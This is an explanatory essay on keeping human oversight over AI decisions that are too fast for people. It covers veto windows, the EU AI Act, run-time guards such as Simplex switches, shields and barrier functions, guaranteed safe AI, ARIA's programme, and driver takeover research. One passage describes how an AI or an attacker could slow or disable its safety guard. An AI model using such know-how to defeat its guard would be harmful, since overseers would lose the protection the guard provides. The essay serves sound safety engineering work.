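With 20 seconds until two aircraft collide, a pilot has time to respond to an instruction but not to analyse the geometry independently. Unlike a collision, a climb can be reversed. The pilot may see something the computer can't detect, such as an aircraft with no working transponder. But the computer also uses information the pilot lacks, because the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates so that one climbs and the other descends. A pilot who improvises can undo that coordination. The default should therefore be to act on the computer's choice. A five-second veto window would use up a quarter of the time, while supervised operation lets the pilot object just as effectively without the wait. Prior approval would be worst, since an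 unanswered proposal would leave both aircraft on a collision course. Today's usual arrangement, in which the pilot flies the manoeuvre, resembles prior approval because nothing happens until the pilot moves the controls. Airlines compensate by training pilots to follow the instruction promptly, so pilots exercise little independent approval in practice.

A grid operator with 30 minutes to end an overload has time to review a proposed action. In the earlier overload example, the power station needs 12 minutes and the simulation 3, which leaves 15 minutes for a person. The operator may know about repair work, a neighbouring grid's plans or a factory that has offered to cut its consumption. Prior approval suits this case, but its value depends partly on how the software presents its proposal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi,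 Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, which it calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool shows evidence for and against a range of options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is intended to draw on the operator's expertise and to discourage both blind acceptance and blanket distrust. The paper also cites a proposal for an assistant that warns the operator early when it has little confidence in its own actions, so that the operator has time to prepare.

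Prior approval can't remain the only form for the whole 30 minutes, though, because approval after minute 18 comes too late to use the power station, and after minute 28 it comes too late for the 2-minute switches. The operator could agree in advance that the software will then announce the disconnection of a named group of customers and carry it out a minute later unless someone objects. Decisions about the same problem would start under prior approval and end under a veto window, within limits people had set months before. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise expect infrastructure to switch between modes or run several at once.

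### Whether advance limits count as oversight

People disagree about what to call limits set in advance on decisions too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood use *control* only for operational measures that prevent failures, either beforehand or while the system runs. They use *oversight* for policy and management work, or work done after the event, which can prevent a failure only by triggering a control. A car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone to supervise each pulse, so engineers control it through its design. On this view, limits set in advance are control, and calling them oversight hides the fact that nobody is supervising the decisions as they happen.

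Manheim and Homewood say that control without a human overseer is sufficient only if engineers have formally described all the relevant systems and scenarios. Engineers do this routinely for a fuel injector, but they can't do it for a car in traffic. A person watching in real time could in principle handle what the engineers left out, but not within 50 milliseconds. So the fastest decisions in an open system may lack both complete control and active oversight. Manheim and Homewood accept that meaningful supervision is not always possible, and hold that a developer has to argue, for each risk, that the chosen methods are enough. Merely stating that there is a human in the loop doesn't show this.

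Gaube and colleagues use the word "oversight" more broadly. Their definition requires people to monitor a system and intervene, and they apply it explicitly to time-critical cases such as autonomous vehicles. The monitoring may happen in several layers, with one person correcting single outputs in real time, developers following the system's behaviour over weeks and retraining it, and compliance officers enforcing the rules. People can oversee a fast machine through the slower layers. Setting limits would meet the definition if people then studied the results and revised the limits, but not if they stopped monitoring the system. Gaube and colleagues share the worry that the word can be empty, and they warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

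A similar argument has gone on for over a decade about *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to the campaign group Article 36, which introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions. The mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and someone must be answerable for that mechanism. Neither condition explicitly requires a person at the controls. A car that brakes in 100 milliseconds could satisfy both if it responds to what people care about, such as pedestrian safety, and someone who understands the car is answerable for how it behaves.

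Liu and Xu want people to make the final decision in all high-risk operations, with AI only in support. Taken literally, this would forbid an AI from making an emergency stop by itself. But they also say that meaningful human control does not require constant operational control, which could allow such a stop. On that reading, the term no longer specifies which decisions people should make and which the AI can make. Critics have made roughly the same complaint. Liu and Xu report that the term has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

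Another answer is to slow the machine to human speed. On this view, people should not delegate a decision that nobody can follow. Whether this is practical depends on where the deadline comes from. Traders' own computers set the pace of a stock market, and an exchange can suspend trading for several minutes so that people can catch up. A car can gain seconds by driving more slowly. But the deadline for a short circuit is physical, and waiting for a person would only let the damage happen. Slowing down has drawbacks even where it is possible. For example, a car that crawls past every parked van delays the traffic behind it.

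The choice of word matters if it leads people to expect protection they don't have. Limits prevent errors that somebody foresaw, and review helps stop an error from recurring, but neither reliably stops the first error of a kind that nobody foresaw. If one such error would be intolerable, a designer should narrow the operating domain until the limits cover all of it, or leave the AI out.

### What the rules require

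The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a safety component as one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. Software that only forecasts electricity prices would probably not qualify. "Road traffic" here means managing traffic, for example with signals. Cars, trains and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws, and EU lawmakers are supposed to add the Act's requirements to those laws.

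Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The oversight measures it allows include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. European law thus treats limits set in advance as part of human oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood's terminology would not.

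A sub-second system can probably comply, but not by having a person check each decision. Article 14 covers the period of use, not every action, so the overseer of an AI relay could review its record each day, tighten its limits and take it out of service. An overseer can reverse an output that trips a circuit breaker, but not one that causes a collision. The requirement to stop in a safe state is harder to meet for an AI that stabilises a grid, because a backup controller has to take over at once. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes without evidence that oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to work out what oversight involves.

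Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. They published one standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Partly because of these delays, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind anyone who runs AI in a power grid. The rules for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" also takes effect on the later date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The definition appears next to the rule for products in the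 Act, which suggests that lawmakers had products in mind, not grids.

Voluntary standards already address fast systems more directly. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, which covers the use of conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. These conventional functions can work in milliseconds because they don't need a person. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system and take control of it in time. When a system makes decisions in less than a second, people can do so only between decisions.

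In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies and partners in several other countries published non-binding guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. It asks operators to consider whether they need AI for the task, test it continually, keep people involved in its decisions, and plan for its failure. Operators can do most of this before or between decisions, even when the decisions themselves are fast. A person can take part in a decision that allows 30 minutes, but not in one that must be made in 50 milliseconds. For decisions that fast, operators can keep people involved only by having them choose the limits, receive the alarms and decide whether the AI stays connected.

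## Guarding decisions that are too fast for people

If nobody has time to check an AI's action, another machine has to. In *run-time assurance*, the AI proposes an action, a guard checks whether it is safe, and a backup controller takes over if it isn't. Engineers usually can't prove that the AI is always right, but with this design they only have to prove that the guard reacts early enough and that the backup can keep the system safe after it takes over. This is easier because both can be small, conventional programs. Some fighter jets use a system of this type to guard a human pilot's actions, pulling the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

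### When the guard has to switch

Nesti and colleagues trace the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, to work in 1994 on safely testing new control software on critical equipment. Engineers expected the new software to perform better but did not yet trust it, so they kept a simpler controller ready as a backup. Engineers who use neural networks are in much the same position.

The switching rule depends on what the backup can do, not on why the AI chose its action. The backup can bring the system to safety from some states (combinations of position, speed and so on) but not from others. Taking over also takes time, during which the AI stays in control. The AI may therefore continue only while the backup can recover from every state the system could reach before the backup acts.

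Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The guard needs 0.2 seconds to check and switch to the backup, which then brakes at 6 m/s². During those 0.2 seconds, the AI could accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s², so the car could cover 4.06 metres (20 × 0.2 + ½ × 3 × 0.2²) and reach 20.6 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 35.36 metres (20.6² ÷ 12). The guard therefore has to start its check by the time the obstacle is about 39.4 metres away.

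A guard that used only the car's present speed would calculate a braking distance of 33.3 metres and wait until the obstacle was that close. If the AI were accelerating at that moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. If the guard acted at 39.4 metres but the road was wet and the brakes could deliver only 5 m/s², the car would need 46.5 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 30 km/h. So the rule's reliability depends on how well the engineers know the backup.

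The rule also works only if the car starts in a recoverable state. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead, the car is already in an unrecoverable state, even though the guard has worked correctly, and braking can only make the collision less severe. To prevent this, the guard would have to treat the hidden space behind the van as a possible obstacle and limit the car's speed in advance.

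The designer also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the guard returned control as soon as the car was recoverable again, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which might make the system unstable. A common solution is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away.

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM International's F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes an architecture that surrounds a complex function, which engineers can't certify in the usual way, with parts that they can: a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and a component that manages the incoming data. The manufacturer still has to work out the switching limits for a particular aircraft.

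### Shields, barrier functions and reachability

Unlike a Simplex guard, which replaces the whole controller, a *shield* removes unsafe actions from the AI's list and lets it choose among the rest. To build a shield, engineers write a simplified model of the system with a limited number of states, and a program works out which actions leave the system able to stay safe from then on.

For example, suppose an AI trades electricity with a large battery that must never fall below 10 per cent charge, because a power station needs that reserve to restart after a blackout. Selling for five minutes uses up to 4 percentage points, so a simple limit would allow a sale at 14 per cent. But a fault can also prevent charging for up to 15 minutes, while the battery's own equipment uses 1 point every five minutes. A shield that accounts for this later drain would forbid selling below 17 per cent. Developers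 can also use a shield during training to block forbidden actions, which Dalrymple (2024) notes in *Safeguarded AI* makes training more efficient. The weakness of a shield is that it depends on an accurate model of the battery. If the model omits the capacity lost in cold weather, the shield will approve sales that it should block.

A *control barrier function* is a formula, *h*, that converts the state of the system into a safety margin. The margin is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The guard allows an action only if

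*dh/dt ≥ −α h*

Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which the margin would change under that action, and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink no faster than *α* times what is left of it, so at the edge it may not shrink at all.

For the car, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and *α* is 1 per second, the inequality allows it to accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 60 metres away. At 53 metres the car may no longer accelerate, at 43 metres it must brake at 3 m/s², and at 33 metres it must brake at the full 6 m/s². These figures leave out the switching delay, which a real design would have to add. The guard picks the permitted action closest to the AI's proposal, so a passenger might notice only that the car accelerates more gently. A Simplex guard would do nothing until 39.4 metres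 and then brake hard.

This method needs equations describing how the machine responds, and a proof that a permitted action always exists. It is hard to find a suitable *h* for a complicated machine. Margins can also conflict, as when braking for an obstacle ahead would bring the car too close to a lorry behind it.

*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states the system might reach within a certain time, whatever the AI does and whatever disturbances occur within stated bounds. It then checks whether any of those states is unsafe. The braking example was a small calculation of this kind, with one obstacle and one direction of travel. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of quantities involved. If a program divides each quantity into 100 steps, two quantities give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Nesti and colleagues warn that the method may need more memory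 and computing power than a real-time system has.

People's freedom of movement also makes safety hard to guarantee. A person who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 9 metres after 3 seconds, and a car that had to avoid that whole circle could hardly pass anyone on a pavement. The car can move under tighter limits on how people are expected to move, but the guarantee fails if someone exceeds them.

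| Guard | What it needs to know | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | Which states the backup can recover from | Too late if the backup is weaker than assumed; too often if the margins are wide |
| Shield | A simplified model of states, actions and their possible results | Allows a dangerous action because the model leaves something out |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid safety margin | Wrong physics, or no action that satisfies every margin |
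| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion and bounds on what everyone else may do | Too slow, or so cautious that the machine can't do its job |

### What the guard can see

Each of these guards starts from a measurement of the current state. If that measurement wrongly shows an empty road, the guard can allow an unsafe action even if its arithmetic is correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat perceiving the surroundings separately from enforcing acceptable behaviour once the surroundings are known. Classical calculations like those above can handle enforcement, but perception is harder because a guard in traffic may need machine learning for it too. A guard that shares the AI's perception will have the same perception errors. In the Uber crash, a guard that relied on the same tracking software would also have failed to predict the pedestrian's path. A guard with its own learned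 perception may make different mistakes, but it still makes some that nobody can predict. A guard that uses no machine learning may be crude, like the emergency system that brakes hard for a cardboard box.

They propose using guards in layers. A guard near the AI may use machine learning and be *unassured*, meaning it probably helps but nobody can justify a figure for how often it fails. Simpler or different systems guard that guard, and the last layer is an *assured* guard, which is conventionally engineered and backed by good evidence that its failures are rare enough.

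The difference between an assured and an unassured guard matters when someone has to state how safe the whole system is. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and an assured guard misses at most one such mistake in 1,000. Then at most one mistake gets through in 10 million hours, as long as the AI and the guard don't tend to fail together. An unassured guard might catch as many mistakes or more, but its owner couldn't claim the 1-in-1,000 figure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from designers who take no credit for the AI's own reliability to designers who rely on it completely.

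An assured guard for a car may cover only a few hazards, though. A laser scanner and a simple program can establish that something solid is 30 metres ahead, but not that a traffic light is red or that a child on the pavement is about to run after a ball. The unassured layers must handle those hazards unless the designer narrows the operating domain to exclude them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce the trust that learned perception requires, including diverse methods and very narrow operating domains that they call "micro-ODDs".

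Crude guards also produce false alarms, which can cause more harm than the guard prevents. Suppose the same AI makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 hours, and each mistake would cause a crash if the guard didn't catch it. If the guard also brakes hard for no reason once every 100 hours, it produces 100 false alarms for each real one. If one false alarm in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash, the guard causes 0.1 crashes for each one it prevents. With a false alarm every 5 hours, it would cause two crashes for each one it prevented, and the car would be safer without it. Operators may also make an annoying guard less sensitive, so that it misses more real dangers.

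### A neural network and its guard on one computer

A guard also needs protection from the AI. If both run as ordinary programs on the same computer, the AI can slow the guard down by using up memory or processor time. An attacker who gets into the AI's software may also be able to switch the guard off. Engineers can put them on separate computers, but this adds weight, cost and power consumption, which matter in a drone or a small robot.

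Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and its guard on one chip and separated them with a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into several virtual ones. The network runs in one virtual computer under Linux, whose large body of code nobody has fully checked. The guard and the backup controller run in another. Only the guard's virtual computer can operate the motors, and it also reads the sensors the guard depends on. It sends measurements to the network and receives a proposed command, which it can ignore.

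The researchers first tried this on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, so the backup must go on balancing it and can't just stop. The guard ran every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. The guard combined two angles and how fast they were changing into a single "instability index", which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. As long as the index is below 1, the backup should be able to recover the pendulum's balance. The guard switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index fell below 0.1. It also checked whether the network's output was fresh, and counted a late output as a fault, like a dangerous one.

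When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The guard switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. In 10,000 measurements, calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds and the switching logic took at most 3.2 microseconds, so the 2- and 4-millisecond cycles accounted for almost all of the delay before a switch.

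Timing on the network's side was much less predictable. A full exchange, in which the network received a measurement and returned a command, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The longest fitted into the 4-millisecond cycle with less than 1 per cent to spare. The test covered 10,000 samples, which at that rate is only 40 seconds of operation. The guard can handle an exchange that overruns the cycle, but the pendulum would then depend on the backup more often.

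The design also departs from the Simplex rule in that the guard tested only the pendulum's present state, not the states it could reach before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in theory push the pendulum beyond recovery between checks. They left out a prediction of future states because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was deliberately small. They also tested points along the edge of that region in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5 per cent, and the backup recovered the pendulum from all of them, though they note that such sampling doesn't guarantee recovery.

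The second experiment used a small four-wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The guard used only a laser scanner, which delivered up to 300,000 points every 100 milliseconds. A conventional program reduced these to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As the rover came closer to an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

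The researchers chose the distances by driving the rover at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s and checking that it stopped in time. When they then threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. To imitate an attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, up to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover weaved more than usual, but the guard kept slowing it near the walls, and the rover reached the end without an emergency stop. Passing data between the two virtual computers and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is negligible in a 100-millisecond cycle.

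Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms, partly because they had made the guard's side zones smaller to prevent them. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so side zones as cautious as the front zone would have stopped the rover constantly. They justified the smaller zones partly by noting that the network can't normally request more than 1 m/s. The guard therefore relies on a limit in the component it is meant to check, and the imitation attack removed that limit. The rover got through safely, but one successful run is weak evidence that it always would.

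The experiments show that the separation works on modest hardware. They are weaker evidence about cars, because both networks were small enough to run without a graphics processor and a corridor with a few obstacles is much simpler than a street. Two isolated programs on one chip also share its power supply. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

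### Guaranteed safe AI

The guards described so far check a few dangerous quantities, such as distance or charge. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the more ambitious step of checking the AI's effects on the world against a full statement of what is acceptable. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss serious faults.

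In the proposal's driverless car example, the specification is a set of rules in order of priority. The world model describes the car, other road users, the road and the weather. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup controller takes over that has fewer rules to satisfy and assumes less about its surroundings. The proposal thus contains a Simplex design, but the main controller has its own proof.

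Proving that a car will be safe for its whole life is probably hopeless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the AI for a limited period. If it isn't verified again by the end of that period, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode. This makes the proof easier, since fewer things can happen in ten seconds than in a year. As with Simplex, it works only if the system can still reach the safe mode from whatever state it is in when the period ends. The verifier also has to finish before the period ends, or the backup will control the system much of the time.

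They give a formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in a million and 20 steps a second, this lower bound is 99.98 per cent for ten seconds but only 93 per cent for an hour. Dividing the hour into 360 ten-second periods doesn't help by itself, because the small risks add up to the same 7 per cent, but it helps if the system compares its model with fresh sensor data at each renewal and falls back when they disagree.

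Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also think the model can list a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The system would then have to be safe for everything in that range.

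This reply is reasonable in principle, but it brings back the problem of the pedestrian who could be anywhere within 9 metres. Allowing for a wide range of behaviour makes the car too cautious to be useful, while allowing for only a narrow range makes the proof depend on people doing what the modellers expected. A proof about a car in traffic would also have to assume more than the rover's guard did, because it would rely on a description of the traffic, whereas the guard relied on the rover's laser scanner and brakes.

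### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to come from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In his original plan for the programme, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would help people to model a task and then ensure that another AI stayed within agreed limits. By the programme's end, he wanted to demonstrate in at least one field, perhaps balancing an electricity grid, that the guarded AI was more efficient and more robust than existing methods. He also planned a backup for whenever verification of the main controller failed.

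The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning shortly before applications closed. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities without a special project. He had also come to think he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

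Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director. ARIA announced in *Safeguarded AI* that it would not hold its planned second round of funding for physical applications. First-round projects, including one on electricity grids, would run to their planned end. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also in *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. She also wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

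As of December 2026, the £59 million programme is still running, and Ammann expects it to finish at the end of 2027. In the current version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, and says a separate team will try to break each result.

Such proofs could still be useful for guards. Nesti and colleagues' design, for example, depends on the hypervisor keeping the two sides apart. Ammann points out that an earlier American programme used formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, on real vehicles, and that the software withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with a crew. But secure software can still carry out a bad decision. Ammann's plan leaves open certifying a main controller, monitor and backup together as a later step. The change means that ARIA's programme may end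 without having tested its original claim, but ARIA's reasons for the change don't suggest that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

### Knowing what to prove

Safety engineers also complain that guaranteed safe AI starts too late. Before anyone can verify a specification, somebody has to find out what could go wrong (*hazard analysis*) and check that the written requirements would prevent it (*requirements validation*). Neither task is among the three components. In the Cruise accident, a specification might well have required the taxi to pull over after a collision. A verifier could have proved that the taxi would do so, and it would still have dragged the pedestrian along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby make the broader criticism that attempts to make AI itself trustworthy often fail to assess the potential harms realistically.

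Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but this assumes that the specification already includes the right harms. They mention hazard identification only as part of a related field, safety engineering. They also want regulators and other outsiders to examine the specifications, which would give more people a chance to notice an omission.

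The ARIA programme went further than the paper. After early feedback, Dalrymple brought the application teams in sooner so that their needs would shape the tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

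These replies mostly concede the point. They sensibly treat hazard analysis as part of writing a good specification, but they don't offer a new method for it. AI may soon make the proofs much easier to produce, and may also help suggest hazards that people have overlooked. But a verifier can't establish that the list of hazards is complete, and a complete list is probably impossible in an open system.

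## Making human intervention work in seconds and minutes

When a decision allows seconds or minutes, a person may catch an error that the guard's designers did not foresee. The person has to notice the error, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out before the last time to decide. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in cars, where a driver takes over from the automation.

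### What slows each step

A driver who is reading may not notice a warning light. Understanding the situation takes longer in traffic because the driver has to locate the other cars, and choosing a response takes longer when the driver could either brake or change lanes. A driver holding a phone must put it down before steering.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) estimated such delays by combining the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. It compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

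| Step most affected | Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | 1.4 seconds shorter |
| Noticing | Eyes closed instead of alert and unoccupied | 1.2 seconds longer |
| Understanding and choosing | Other traffic instead of an empty road | 0.5 seconds longer |
| Understanding and choosing | Second takeover instead of the first | 1.0 second shorter |
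| Acting | Holding a device in the hand | 1.3 seconds longer |

The division into steps is approximate because most experiments measured only the total time. The figures for warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and understand the request. In a control room, understanding the problem probably takes longer than acting on it. An operator can click a button in a second but may need ten minutes to find out why a line is overloaded.

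The machine can also obstruct a person's attempt to correct it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers used a simulated car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted their corrections. They were mostly young people from one university, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

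### How long drivers take

The meta-analysis covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time, measured from the request or hazard to the driver's intervention, averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, since drivers with more time often use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position.

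An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, described in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), 26 people drove at a simulated 70 miles per hour and took over when there was no emergency. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

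Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and calculated that 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers took 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were probably trained testers who expected trouble, so the figure doesn't show that ordinary drivers are faster on real roads. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their own averages to decide how much notice is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

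The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds of notice. Many experiments use 7 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 233 metres in that time, so the software has to detect situations it can't handle at least that far ahead. On average, the recommended notice was 6 seconds longer than the takeover itself. Drivers need those seconds to complete the manoeuvre after they first move the wheel or pedals.

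### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Some researchers stop timing a takeover when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues stop at the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Neither method measures how well the driver is driving.

In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 15 drivers had to steer around an obstacle after a takeover request. They hardly steered in the first second, tended to steer too far between 2 and 6 seconds, and became steadier after that. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), 37 drivers on a simulated motorway needed 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane. The studies measured different things, so a driver may get past an obstacle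 in 6 seconds and still wander within the lane half a minute later.

How long drivers take to clear a hazard also depends on its type. In *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to clear an unexpected pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear a crash ahead. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task made no significant difference to these times. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since slowing down for a pedestrian takes time.

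Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

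This does not show that taking over made the situation more dangerous, since drivers tend to intervene while a danger is growing and brakes need time to work. But it is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active during a takeover. If a designer counts the handover as complete when the automation switches off, the car may lose protection just before the most dangerous moment.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

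In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators get little practice while the machine works normally, but have to handle the unusual cases, which require the most skill. Bainbridge also cited research showing that people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens.

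People check a system less when it behaves reliably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch a system that corrected engine faults automatically. The volunteers noticed 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system noticed almost all the faults it missed, so the faults were easy enough to see.

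Even people who are watching may lose *situation awareness*, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people drive a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some of these drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

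*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Half also had a computer that usually pointed out problems. When the computer missed a problem that the gauges showed, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer facing the same events.

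People who rely on automation may also lose skill, although the evidence on AI is still thin. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

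### Estimating how often nobody responds in time

Safety engineers sometimes need a probability that the operators will miss a deadline. Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic published a formula for this in 1984, the *human cognitive reliability* curve, based on tests in nuclear power plant simulators. It depends mainly on the ratio between the time available, *T*, and the median time that crews need, *M*:

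*P = exp(−xᶜ)*, where *x = (T/M − b) ÷ a*

Here *P* is the probability of no response in time, and *a*, *b* and *c* depend on how familiar the task is. If the time available equals the median, the formula gives about 50 per cent, as it should.

In a published example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew must insert the control rods by hand. A crew typically needs 10 seconds to detect the failure and 15 to act. The analysts multiplied this total by 1.28 to allow for stress, giving a median response time of 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds, or 2.47 times the median. For a well-practised task, *a* is 0.407, *b* is 0.7 and *c* is 1.2, so *x* is 4.35 and the probability that the crew fails to respond in time is 0.29 per cent.

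The result changes greatly if the analyst classifies the task differently:

| Type of task | *a*, *b*, *c* | No response within 79 seconds | Time needed to reduce this to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well practised, almost automatic | 0.407, 0.7, 1.2 | 0.29 per cent | 2.7 times the median |
| Following a known procedure | 0.601, 0.6, 0.9 | 6.2 per cent | 5.7 times the median |
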